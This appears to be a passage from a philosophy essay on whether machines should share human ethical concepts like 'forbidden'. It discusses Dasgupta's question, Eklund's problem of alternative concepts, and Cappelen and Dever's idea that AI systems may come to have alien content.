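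The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta asks whether we should give machines our ethical concepts or different ones. A safe machine may not need to mean what we mean by "forbidden", because our concept suits beings who resent one another, feel guilty and apologise. A concept that connected violations with repair and prevention, and left out guilt and resentment, might suit a robot that feels nothing. Engineers might also think that we have been guided by the wrong concepts, and that a machine could do better.

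There is a practical reason to give machines our concept of prohibition. The townspeople can argue with the critic about the benches because they think it is denying what they believe. If it instead said that keeping visitors off the benches was "forbidden\*", a word of its own, they could agree and change nothing, because they would still have to decide whether to care about what is forbidden\*. Eklund's problem about alternative concepts also arises for the engineers, because they have to use one of our concepts to ask which concept a machine *should* have.

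The engineers may also have less choice than the question suggests. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever argue that AI systems could have contents unlike any of ours, and that their states could get those contents in a different way from ours. A machine that learned "forbidden" from our sentences might then mean something else by it, even if nobody intended this. Cappelen and Dever think we could still find ways to communicate with such a machine. The townspeople might learn to predict which acts it would call forbidden, and even find its warnings useful, without taking them as answers to their own question about what they must not do.
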